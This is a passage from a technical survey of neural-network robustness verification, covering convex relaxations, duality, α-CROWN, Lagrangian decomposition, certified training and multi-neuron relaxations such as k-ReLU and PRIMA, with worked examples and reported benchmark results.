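which is easy to minimise because no remaining constraint connects the y's to x1. At λ = 0 the minimum is −1.4, the same as the IBP bound. It rises to −0.9 at λ = 0.5 and −0.4 at λ = 1, then falls to −1.9 at λ = 1.5. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this lower bound as high as possible. Here the best value is −0.4, which equals the LP's optimum.

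A dual method can stop at any time and still return a valid bound, but a method that searches among the allowed points of the original minimisation (the primal problem) has to finish to guarantee one. For example, x1 = x2 = 0 with y1 = y2 = 1 satisfies every constraint of the LP and has a margin of 0.6. If a solver stopped there, the positive margin would look like a proof of robustness, although the LP's minimum is −0.4.

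### Two theorems on what duality can achieve

Theorem 4.1 of Salman and colleagues states that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. This property, called strong duality, is standard for linear programs, but the theorem also covers relaxations with curved sides, such as the tightest one for the sigmoid. It assumes that the functions bounding each activation from above and below have a finite Lipschitz constant on [l, u], which limits how steep they can be. The triangle meets this condition because its sides have slopes between 0 and 1.

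The usual way to prove strong duality for nonlinear convex problems is Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. Verification problems can fail this condition. Suppose a neuron's weights are all 0 and its bias is −1, so that z is always −1, but the verifier uses the looser bounds l = −1 and u = 1. The constraints then allow only the corner (−1, 0) of the triangle, which doesn't satisfy all the inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid Slater's condition by proving that a small shift in the constraints lowers the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of the shift.

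Theorem 4.1 implies that taking the dual of the relaxed problem can't improve on the relaxation. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the original non-convex problem. It keeps the exact equation y = ReLU(z), with a multiplier λ, and gives each equation z = Wx + b a multiplier μ. Since this formulation doesn't use the triangle relaxation, one might expect its dual to give better bounds.

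Theorem 4.2 rules this out. The best bound from the dual of the original problem equals the best bound from the dual of the tightest layerwise relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle LP. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the ReLU case. The reason is that the multipliers separate the neurons from each other. For each neuron, the verifier has to minimise

μ·z − λ·ReLU(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u,

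which is a linear function of the point (z, ReLU(z)) on the graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore changes nothing.

For the two-neuron example, take λ = 1 and the same μ between 0 and 1 for both neurons. The lower bound on the margin is

2.6 + 2·min(−2μ, 2μ − 2) − 2μ,

where −2μ comes from the graph's left end and 2μ − 2 from its right end. The bound is highest at μ = 1/2, where it is −0.4 again, although the true minimum is 0.6. At that μ the two ends of the graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), give equal values. The LP's false solution, z = 1 and y = 1.5, lies on the line between them, three quarters of the way to (2, 2).

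Theorem 4.2 requires each activation layer to be "non-interactive", meaning that no two of its outputs depend on the same input. This holds for ReLU, the sigmoid and any other activation applied to each entry separately, and for max pooling if the pooled regions don't overlap. The theorem also requires the relaxation to be the convex hull of each activation.

Together, the theorems show that the tightest layerwise relaxation, its dual and the dual of the original problem have the same optimal value. Salman and colleagues call this value a convex relaxation barrier, because no method that relaxes each activation separately can give a tighter bound from the same pre-activation bounds. In their experiments, this value was often far from the true answer.

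### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle LP is a network that runs backwards, much like the one used to compute gradients. This network performs the backward substitution of Fast-Lin and CROWN with the signs reversed. Each neuron's dual variable v is minus the accumulated coefficient of the neuron's output. At an unstable neuron, the network multiplies v by u/(u − l) when v is positive, corresponding to the upper line, and by α when v is negative, corresponding to the lower line.

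If v_in is the vector that reaches the input and x0 is the centre of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the bound is

constant − v_in·x0 − ε·‖v_in‖₁ + the sum of l·max(v, 0) over the unstable neurons,

where the sum uses the values of v after this multiplication, and the constant collects the contributions of the biases.

For the two-neuron example, v starts as (1, 1) and becomes (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying by the transposed weights gives v_in = (1, 0). Each of the two unstable neurons contributes −2 · 1/2 = −1, so the bound is 2.6 − 0 − 1 − 2 = −0.4.

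The sum over unstable neurons collects the constant terms of the upper lines. Salman and colleagues derive the same pass for general linear bounds and show that each method corresponds to a choice of α. Setting α to u/(u − l), the slope Wong and Kolter use in practice, gives Fast-Lin, and setting it by CROWN's slope rule gives CROWN.

In the dual, the triangle's two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, each have a multiplier. When v is negative, these multipliers must add up to |v|, and α is the fraction that goes to y ≥ z. An α strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the LP has an optimal solution at the corner z = 0, where the two sides meet. For example, the LP for the bound on S − x1 reaches its minimum at x1 = x2 = 0, and the best α is 1/2.

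Every α between 0 and 1 satisfies the dual's constraints, so by weak duality each one gives a sound bound. Wong and Kolter could therefore fix α and compute bounds without an LP solver, which made the method fast enough to use during training. One of their convolutional networks for MNIST had a guaranteed test error below 5.8% against any perturbation with ℓ∞ norm up to 0.1.

### Tuning the slopes

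Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, optimise α instead of fixing it. Their method is now known as α-CROWN. For given slopes, the backward pass produces a linear function L(x, α) that is at most the margin for every input x. α-CROWN looks for

the maximum over α of the minimum of L(x, α) over the ball.

The inner minimum has the exact formula based on the dual norm, so software for training neural networks can compute its gradient with respect to α. Each step moves α in the direction that raises the bound, then resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. For S − x1, with one slope shared by both neurons, the bound is −|2α − 1|. At α = 1, the gradient is −2, so one step of size 0.25 moves α to 1/2 and raises the bound from −1 to the LP's value, 0.

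Xu and colleagues point out that if the pre-activation bounds l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP's optimum. Gradient steps may stop short of it. The equality also requires l and u to hold for every relaxed solution of the earlier layers. Bounds from IBP or a backward pass meet this requirement, but a split constraint, such as "this neuron's input is at least 0", generally does not. The LP then excludes all inputs that violate the constraint, while the backward pass only uses it to replace the neuron's two lines with one. Later verifiers add multipliers for split constraints.

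α-CROWN can also beat an LP, because the slopes in earlier layers affect l and u in later ones. An LP solver has to treat l and u as constants, since making them variables would multiply variables together and the problem would no longer be linear.

To see the effect, take the extra neuron T = ReLU(S − 1) again and bound T − x1 from above. The true maximum is 1. With lower slopes of 1 in the first layer, S − 1 lies in [−3, 2], and T's upper line is 0.4·(S + 2). The LP with these bounds gives T − x1 ≤ 2.2. If the first layer's lower slopes are α instead, the lower limit on S − 1 becomes −1 − 2α, and the backward pass gives

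T − x1 ≤ 1 + (2 + 4α)/(3 + 2α).

Lowering α from 1 to 0 reduces the bound on T − x1 from 2.2 to about 1.67. The improvement comes entirely from the tighter range for S − 1, because the bound itself uses only upper lines.

This does not break the barrier. An LP that uses the tuned range [−1, 2] also gives 1.67, and a separate LP for the minimum of S would have found that range. Tighter values of l and u always shrink the triangle, so solving an LP for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, gives bounds that are never looser than those from α-CROWN. On a larger network, Xu and colleagues found that their tuned bounds quickly became tighter than those from an LP with the initial l and u, but an LP with the tuned l and u was slightly tighter still.

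The main advantage of α-CROWN is speed. Xu and colleagues tested it inside a branch-and-bound verifier on a CIFAR-10 network. On the easiest group of properties, the verifier took 522 seconds on average when it solved LPs on a CPU and 94 seconds when it tuned slopes on a GPU, splitting one part of the problem at a time in both cases. With untuned backward passes, it took 587 seconds even though it processed many parts in parallel, because the bounds were too loose.

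*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates two sources of error in such bounds. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of values that reach a layer with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from the linear bounds placed on the activations over that simpler set. α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, because with the best slopes its linear bound has the same minimum there as the real activations. In the two-neuron example, S and its linear upper bound both have a maximum of 4 over the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The loss is geometric, because the pairs (z1, z2) fill only a diamond, over which S never exceeds 2.

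### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues solve the triangle LP by splitting it into small problems. They make two copies of every neuron's input z. One copy, z_A, is the output of the preceding linear layer. The other, z_B, goes into the triangle. They add ρ·(z_B − z_A) to the objective, where ρ is a multiplier that penalises any difference between the copies.

Each small problem is then simple to solve. For the input box, the sign of each coefficient determines which end of the range to choose. For each unstable neuron, comparing the triangle's three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), is enough. The sum of the minima is a valid lower bound for any ρ. To improve the bound, the algorithm moves ρ in the direction z_B − z_A, which changes the penalty wherever the copies differ.

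In the two-neuron example, setting ρ = 0 for both neurons gives the IBP bound of −1.4. Both triangles have their best corner at (2, 2), so z_B = 2. All inputs are equally good when ρ = 0, so we can choose x1 = x2 = 0, which gives z_A = 0. A step of size 0.25 therefore raises ρ to 1/2 for both neurons, and the bound becomes −0.4, which is the LP's optimum.

The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same best value, but it needs two sets of multipliers, μ and λ, to reach it. Bunel and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, decomposition with ρ = μ always gives a bound at least as tight as the Dvijotham dual, whatever λ is. In the two-neuron example, the Dvijotham dual gives −2.4 with μ = 1/2 and a poor choice of λ = 1/2, while decomposition with ρ = 1/2 gives −0.4.

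This advantage carries over to larger networks. Bunel and colleagues ran several LP methods inside the same branch-and-bound search on a deep CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property. With the commercial solver Gurobi on one CPU core, 54% of the properties timed out. On a GPU, 9.6% timed out with the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues and 7.2% with decomposition. A variant that also adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement, which allows the best step size to be computed exactly, reduced timeouts to 6.8%.

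Decomposition can give tighter bounds than the LP if its small problems keep more of the dependence between neurons. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) obtains such bounds by using zonotopes.

The table compares the methods for computing a lower bound on a margin. Unless otherwise noted, the LP optimum is for the same fixed l and u, without split constraints.

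| Method | View | Freedom in the bounds | Relation to the LP optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General LP solver | Primal or dual | All the LP's variables | Equal once solved |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | Primal | None: α = u/(u − l) | Equal or looser |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | Primal | α set by a rule | Equal or looser |
| Wong and Kolter | Dual | Any α in [0, 1], but fixed at u/(u − l) in practice | Equal at the best α; same as Fast-Lin in practice |
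| α-CROWN, fixed l and u | Primal or dual | α tuned by gradient steps | Equal at the best α |
| α-CROWN, tuned l and u | Primal or dual | α tuned in all layers | Can beat an LP with the initial l and u, but not one solved for every hidden neuron |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Dual of the original problem | Multipliers μ and λ | Equal at the best multipliers |
| Lagrangian decomposition | Dual of the relaxed problem | Multipliers ρ | Equal at the best multipliers |

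## How much precision is lost by relaxing one neuron at a time?

The optimum of the triangle LP is the tightest bound that a verifier can reach if it relaxes each neuron separately. In 2019, Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier and measured how far it lies from the true value.

### The barrier experiment

To compute the barrier for each test image, Salman and colleagues solved LPs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one LP for each incorrect class. The experiments used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

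They trained some networks normally, some on adversarial examples found by PGD, and some on the guaranteed bound from Wong and Kolter's LP dual. They then compared the exact LP with Wong and Kolter's greedy backward pass, PGD attacks, and mixed-integer programming, which finds the true answer given enough time.

The robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the ball. An attack gives a lower bound on this share by finding counterexamples, and a verifier gives an upper bound by proving images robust. The table shows results on MNIST for MLP-B, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

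| Training | ε | Error on clean images | Attack finds | True robust error | Exact LP's upper bound | Greedy upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LP dual | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
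| LP dual | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The true robust error is given as a range where mixed-integer programming reached its one-hour limit on some images. For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the attack and the greedy bound are about 55 percentage points apart, and solving the LP exactly narrows that gap by only 10 points. Much of the remaining gap is due to the relaxation. Mixed-integer programming proved 65.63% of the images robust and the LP only 38.41%, so at least 27% of the images are robust but no single-neuron relaxation can prove it. The other 18 points are unexplained because mixed-integer programming ran out of time.

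For the network trained with the LP dual, the exact LP comes within 3 points of the true value at ε = 0.1 and within 0.4 points at ε = 0.3. But at ε = 0.3, the network misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed images.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using only ten images per data set because the search took so much computation. On MNIST, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or with PGD, and less than 1.5 times for those trained with the LP dual. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2 for all the networks. Some of this gap may come from weak attacks, since PGD only gives an upper bound on the true radius.

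### Where the loss comes from

Each unstable neuron adds its own error. The upper side of its triangle lies up to −u·l/(u − l) above the ReLU, and this gap shrinks towards 0 as l or u approaches 0. A larger ε widens the intervals and makes more neurons unstable, which helps explain why the LP does much better at ε = 0.03 than at 0.1.

The verifier loses more precision because it considers each neuron's range separately. Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss, which comes from enlarging the set of values that reach a layer. They distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from the linear bounds over the enlarged set.

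The two-neuron example can show both kinds of loss. CROWN's slope rule gives a loose lower bound on S − x1. This is a functional loss, since changing the slopes to 1/2 removes it.

The failure to prove that S stays below 2.6 has a geometric cause. Over the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], the lowest linear upper bound on S is

(z1 + z2)/2 + 2,

because the bound has to cover the corner (2, 2), where S would be 4. But the pairs that inputs can produce fill only the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Over the diamond, the bound

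(z1 + z2)/2 + 1

is enough. It equals S at all four corners, and since S is convex, it can't rise above the bound anywhere between them. Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives S ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the property. Treating the diamond as a square raises the bound from 2 to 3.

The LP excludes the pair (2, 2) but still uses the looser bound, because no constraint on a single neuron can tighten it. The missing inequality, y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, involves both neurons.

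Geometric loss can be much larger in wide layers. If the true set for a layer of 100 neurons is a ball, the corners of the smallest box around it are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. α-CROWN, which uses boxes, proved none of the images robust, while a method that keeps more of the set's shape proved 90.5% of them robust. Attacks failed on 98.5% of the images, so nearly all of α-CROWN's failures came from loose bounds.

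Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this buildup in IBP the wrapping effect. It occurs even without ReLUs. If the weights of the two-neuron example are applied twice, the second layer computes z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2. Both lie in [−2, 2], but IBP gives [−4, 4]. Every further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers IBP's intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

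The LP handles these linear layers exactly, but its errors compound through the pre-activation bounds. In the two-neuron example, its upper bound on S is 1.5 times the true maximum of S, and its upper bound on the extra neuron T = ReLU(S − 1) is twice the true maximum of T.

### Why training changes the gap

A verifier's lower bound is the true worst-case margin minus the relaxation's error. Normal training doesn't optimize either one. Training on PGD examples increases the margin at the points the attack finds, but the relaxation's error can stay large. Training on the lower bound itself encourages both a larger margin and a smaller error.

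Making neurons stable is one way to reduce the error. If both neurons in the two-neuron example had a bias of 2, their inputs would never be negative and the LP would be exact. But S would then be 2·x1 + 4, which is linear. Networks that are easy to verify can similarly be less accurate because they have fewer of the bends that help them fit the data.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) measures how training affects IBP's error. It uses propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. In a network without activations, the smallest box comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so it misses any cancellation between positive and negative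 paths. In the two-neuron example, when both neurons are on, x2 has no effect on S because its two paths cancel. IBP counts both paths, which gives a tightness of 1/2.

A randomly initialised network has many such cancellations. For two linear layers with d neurons between them, the expected tightness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and is only about 0.056 at d = 500. Expected tightness also falls exponentially with depth. IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, this condition typically leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix free to choose, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

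Mao and colleagues compared training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For ReLU networks, they computed tightness for very small boxes around each image. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole ball. The accuracies for IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | ε | IBP tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
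|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Because the triangle LP accounts for cancellations in linear layers, a tightness of 0.001 does not mean that the LP is a thousand times too loose. The table shows how strongly the training method affects IBP's error, and how much accuracy is lost by reducing it. At the smaller radius, the certified networks with the lowest tightness also have the highest certified accuracy. At the larger radius, SABR and IBP certify more images than IBP-R.

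### Why loose bounds can be good for training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds, although they prove more, gave worse results when used for training. They trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations and measured how many test images each could certify at ε = 0.3. IBP certified 86.8%, CROWN 70.2%, and the equal-slope lines of Fast-Lin and DeepZ 69.8%, even though IBP was by far the weakest of these methods on a normally trained network.

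A perfect optimiser would not produce this result when one relaxation is always tighter than the other. If the looser relaxation can certify a network on an image, the tighter one can too, so the tighter one's best achievable result can't be worse. Yet hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP, reached only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the optimisation, and found that some tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous while others make it very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

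CROWN's slope rule can make its bound discontinuous. In the two-neuron example, u = |l| = 2, so the rule sets both lower slopes to 1 and gives S ≥ −2. If we lower both biases even slightly, |l| exceeds u, the slopes switch to 0 and the bound jumps to 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. IBP's bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to make tighter relaxations usable by smoothing the loss.

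Loose bounds during training do not weaken the final guarantee, because a more precise verifier can check the finished network. SABR's training loss is not even a valid bound on the worst case, since its small box leaves out part of the ball. Mao and colleagues found that shrinking this box improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until the tightness fell below about 0.5.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best certified training methods are still based on IBP. It compares the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy that several methods could reach when tuned with the same search budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the methods differed modestly, and plain IBP was among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority. At ε = 2/255, the best methods were SABR and MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with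 a loss on adversarial examples. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when the older ones are properly tuned.

The absolute accuracies reported in this field are probably too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this too in their main comparison. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, every method did worse.

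### Can a different network avoid the loss?

The barrier experiment used particular networks, but many networks can compute the same function, and rewriting a network might make a loose bound tight. For example, |x| on [−1, 1] can be written as 2·ReLU(x) − x or as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With lower slope 0, linear bound propagation gives a minimum of −1 for the first form and the correct minimum of 0 for the second. The triangle LP gives the exact range, [0, 1], for both.

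*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions each relaxation can express precisely. It defines this to mean that some finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation gives that network's exact minimum and maximum on every input box. The table gives the paper's results for continuous piecewise linear functions, together with earlier results for IBP. "Monotone" means never decreasing or never increasing.

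| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | All functions of one input | All convex monotone functions of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear bounds with lower slopes all 0 or all 1 | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle LP | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |

IBP can be exact for monotone functions because a network can build them from ramps that all rise or all fall. The ramps reach their maxima at the same end of the interval, and their minima at the other, so adding their separate ranges loses no precision. The absolute value needs one part that falls and one that rises, and these reach their maxima at opposite ends. On [−1, 1], IBP therefore gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1. No other finite network for |x| makes IBP exact on every interval either.

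The triangle LP succeeds on convex functions of one input for a similar reason. The tightest concave upper bound on a convex function over an interval is the straight line between its endpoints. If we add several convex functions, the lines for each add up to the line for the sum, so relaxing each ReLU separately loses no precision.

With two inputs, the neurons can depend on different directions. In the two-neuron example, the upper bound on ReLU(z1) at the origin is the average of its values at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square. The upper bound on ReLU(z2) is the average of its values at the other two corners. Each average is 1, so the LP allows S = 2 at the origin. Averaging S over either pair of opposite corners gives only 1.

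The maximum of two inputs, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), is the simplest case of this failure. When x and y both lie in [0, 1], x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper side gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this bound is 3/2, but the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that for every finite ReLU network that computes this function, the triangle LP is inexact on some box. The same is true of every other single-neuron relaxation, since none is tighter than the triangle.

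Their proof looks at a small box centred on the line x = y. A finite network has only finitely many bends, so there is a point on this line near which each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly where x = y. On a small enough box around that point, a single-layer network of the form

b + w1·x + w2·y + a·ReLU(x − y)

can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle LP's bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). Its bound is too loose, so the bound for the original network must be too loose as well.

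The theorem still allows an exact bound on one particular box. In the two-neuron example, S never exceeds 2, so the network S′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − S) computes the same function on the input square. The output of its last ReLU can't be negative, so the LP proves S′ ≤ 2, which is exact. On the smaller square where x1 and x2 lie in [−1/2, 1/2], the true maximum is 1, but the LP gives 1.5 for both S and S′. The added neuron is always on there, so it doesn't tighten the bound. S′ also doesn't make the original property easier to prove, because showing that S and S′ agree requires knowing that S ≤ 2.

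The theorem also does not rule out bounds that are almost exact. Baader and colleagues cite a 2020 result that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error above 0, some finite ReLU network approximates the function so that even IBP's bounds on every box are within that error of the function's true minimum and maximum. Accurate networks with tight bounds therefore exist, but training has not come close to finding them. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, no method certified more than about 31% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

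## Does relaxing several neurons together remove the limit?

The triangle LP fails on the two-neuron example because it lacks the inequality y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, which constrains the two neurons jointly. A verifier can overcome the single-neuron limit by relaxing several neurons together. It can also relax one neuron at a time but relate its output to all of its inputs, instead of only to their weighted sum z. Either approach proves the property in the example, but neither makes a verifier complete.

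### Joint constraints on a group of neurons

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of k unstable neurons from the same layer together. For each group, it starts with a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, that contains every combination of values the k inputs can take. It cuts the polytope into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of on and off states. Every ReLU is linear within a piece, so the piece's inputs and their outputs together form another polytope. The convex hull of these new polytopes is the tightest convex relaxation of the group for the starting polytope.

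Singh and colleagues illustrate this on a network with the same first layer as the two-neuron example. The polytope is the diamond of possible pairs (z1, z2), which the two ReLUs cut into four triangles. The corners of these triangles, written as (z1, z2, y1, y2), are

(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0).

Five inequalities describe their convex hull:

y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ z1, y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ z2 and 2·y1 + 2·y2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

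The last one is the missing inequality, which gives the exact bound S ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

The gain depends on starting from the diamond. Over the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], any value of z1 can occur with any value of z2, so the joint graph is the product of the two separate graphs. Because the convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls, the joint hull is the product of the two original triangles, and the bound on S stays at 3. Singh and colleagues prove that k-ReLU is strictly tighter than the triangles when at least one group's polytope is smaller than its box.

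Finding the exact polytope for a group takes a lot of computation in a deep network. k-ReLU instead uses a faster verifier to bound every sum of the k inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, or 8 for two neurons and 242 for five. In the two-neuron example, the 8 inequalities bound z1, z2, z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 from both sides, which describes the diamond exactly.

Computing the hulls limits the size of the groups, because a group of k neurons has 2^k pieces and the time to compute its hull can grow exponentially with k. kPoly, the verifier that combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, computes hulls for at most three neurons at a time. It covers a group of five by computing a hull for each of the ten subsets of three.

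On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the ten outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. On average across the ten outputs, groups of three gave intervals about eight times narrower than triangles did. kPoly proved 506 of 950 images robust on this network, while DeepPoly proved 259, but kPoly took an average of 464 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 0.9.

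Some of that gain comes from a mixed-integer encoding that kPoly uses for the second layer of such networks. The effect of the joint constraints is clearer on a small convolutional MNIST network, where kPoly did not use this encoding. Out of 100 images, kPoly proved 20 robust with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, kPoly proved only two more images robust than DeepPoly (245 versus 243 of 290), probably because the training had already removed most of the relaxation's error.

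### Approximate hulls for more groups

k-ReLU divides a layer into separate groups, so it misses dependencies between neurons in different groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, use many overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons. To afford them, PRIMA replaces the exact hull with an approximation.

PRIMA adds the outputs one at a time. For the diamond, it splits the region by the sign of z1, then splits each half by the sign of z2. It adds y2 to each quarter and joins the quarters within each half, which requires only three-dimensional hulls. Then it adds y1 and joins the two halves in four dimensions. The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions and loses precision slowly beyond that.

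PRIMA joins two polytopes using a geometric duality that turns their convex hull into an intersection of two other polytopes. To compute the intersection, it adds all the constraints of one polytope to the other at once, whereas the standard method adds them one by one and the number of corners can grow at every step. PRIMA draws lines from corners that satisfy the new constraints to corners that violate them, and keeps the first point where each line meets a new constraint. The computed intersection can miss some corners and so be too small. Because the duality reverses inclusion, the resulting hull may be too large but never too small, which keeps the relaxation sound. Each join takes time polynomial in the number of constraints and corners.

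Müller and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than computing exact hulls in the hard cases. Compared with earlier verifiers, PRIMA proved robustness for up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

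Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the cost by choosing which neurons to relax jointly. They built their method into Marabou, a verifier that searches by splitting cases. The method works in rounds:

1. Run DeepPoly to bound every neuron.
2. Score each unstable neuron with a rule adapted from branch and bound, where a similar score picks the neuron to split.
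3. Take the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.
4. Compute joint inequalities for these neurons.
5. Solve LPs with the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

Step 4 fixes the coefficients of each inequality in advance and looks for the smallest valid constant. In the two-neuron example, one of the inequalities has the form

(y1 − z1/2) + (y2 − z2/2) ≤ t.

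The separate upper lines give t = 2. The method finds a smaller t by checking each combination of on and off states. If both neurons are on, the left side equals (z1 + z2)/2 = x1. If only the first is on, it equals (z1 − z2)/2 = x2. The other two cases give −x2 and −x1. None of these can exceed 1, so t = 1 is valid and gives the missing inequality. For d neurons there are 3^d − 2d − 1 patterns of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons and 20 for three.

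Shmuel and Katz tested 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with partial multi-neuron relaxation. With full multi-neuron relaxation, which computes joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, it solved 94. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, Marabou solved 98 of 100 queries with partial relaxation, 33 with DeepPoly and none with full relaxation.

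The full method did better on a network with multiplication and softmax layers, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. The average time per solved query was 619 seconds for the partial method, 751 for DeepPoly and 4,622 for the full method, although each average covers a different set of queries. Marabou used the joint inequalities only before its search began, and the full method was Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, so the experiment is not a direct comparison with k-ReLU or PRIMA.

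### Relaxing a neuron together with its weights

The triangle relates a neuron's output y only to z, although many different inputs can produce the same z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead take the convex hull of y = ReLU(w·x + b) over the whole input vector x, with each x_i in its own interval. Here x is the input to the layer, which can be the network's input or the previous layer's outputs.

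The first neuron in the example is y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2). Since x1 ≤ 1, the sum x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative, so y1 ≤ 1 + x2. By the same argument, y1 ≤ 1 + x1. The upper side of the triangle, y1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, is the average of these two inequalities, so it is weaker than the pair. The second neuron satisfies y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding this to y1 ≤ 1 + x2 gives the exact bound S ≤ 2, although no single constraint involves both neurons.

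For the general formula, let lo_i be the end of the interval for x_i where w_i·x_i is smallest, and hi_i the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at lo and the others at hi. Choose I and one more input h so that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes ℓ negative. Then

y ≤ Σ w_i·(x_i − lo_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − lo_h)/(hi_h − lo_h),

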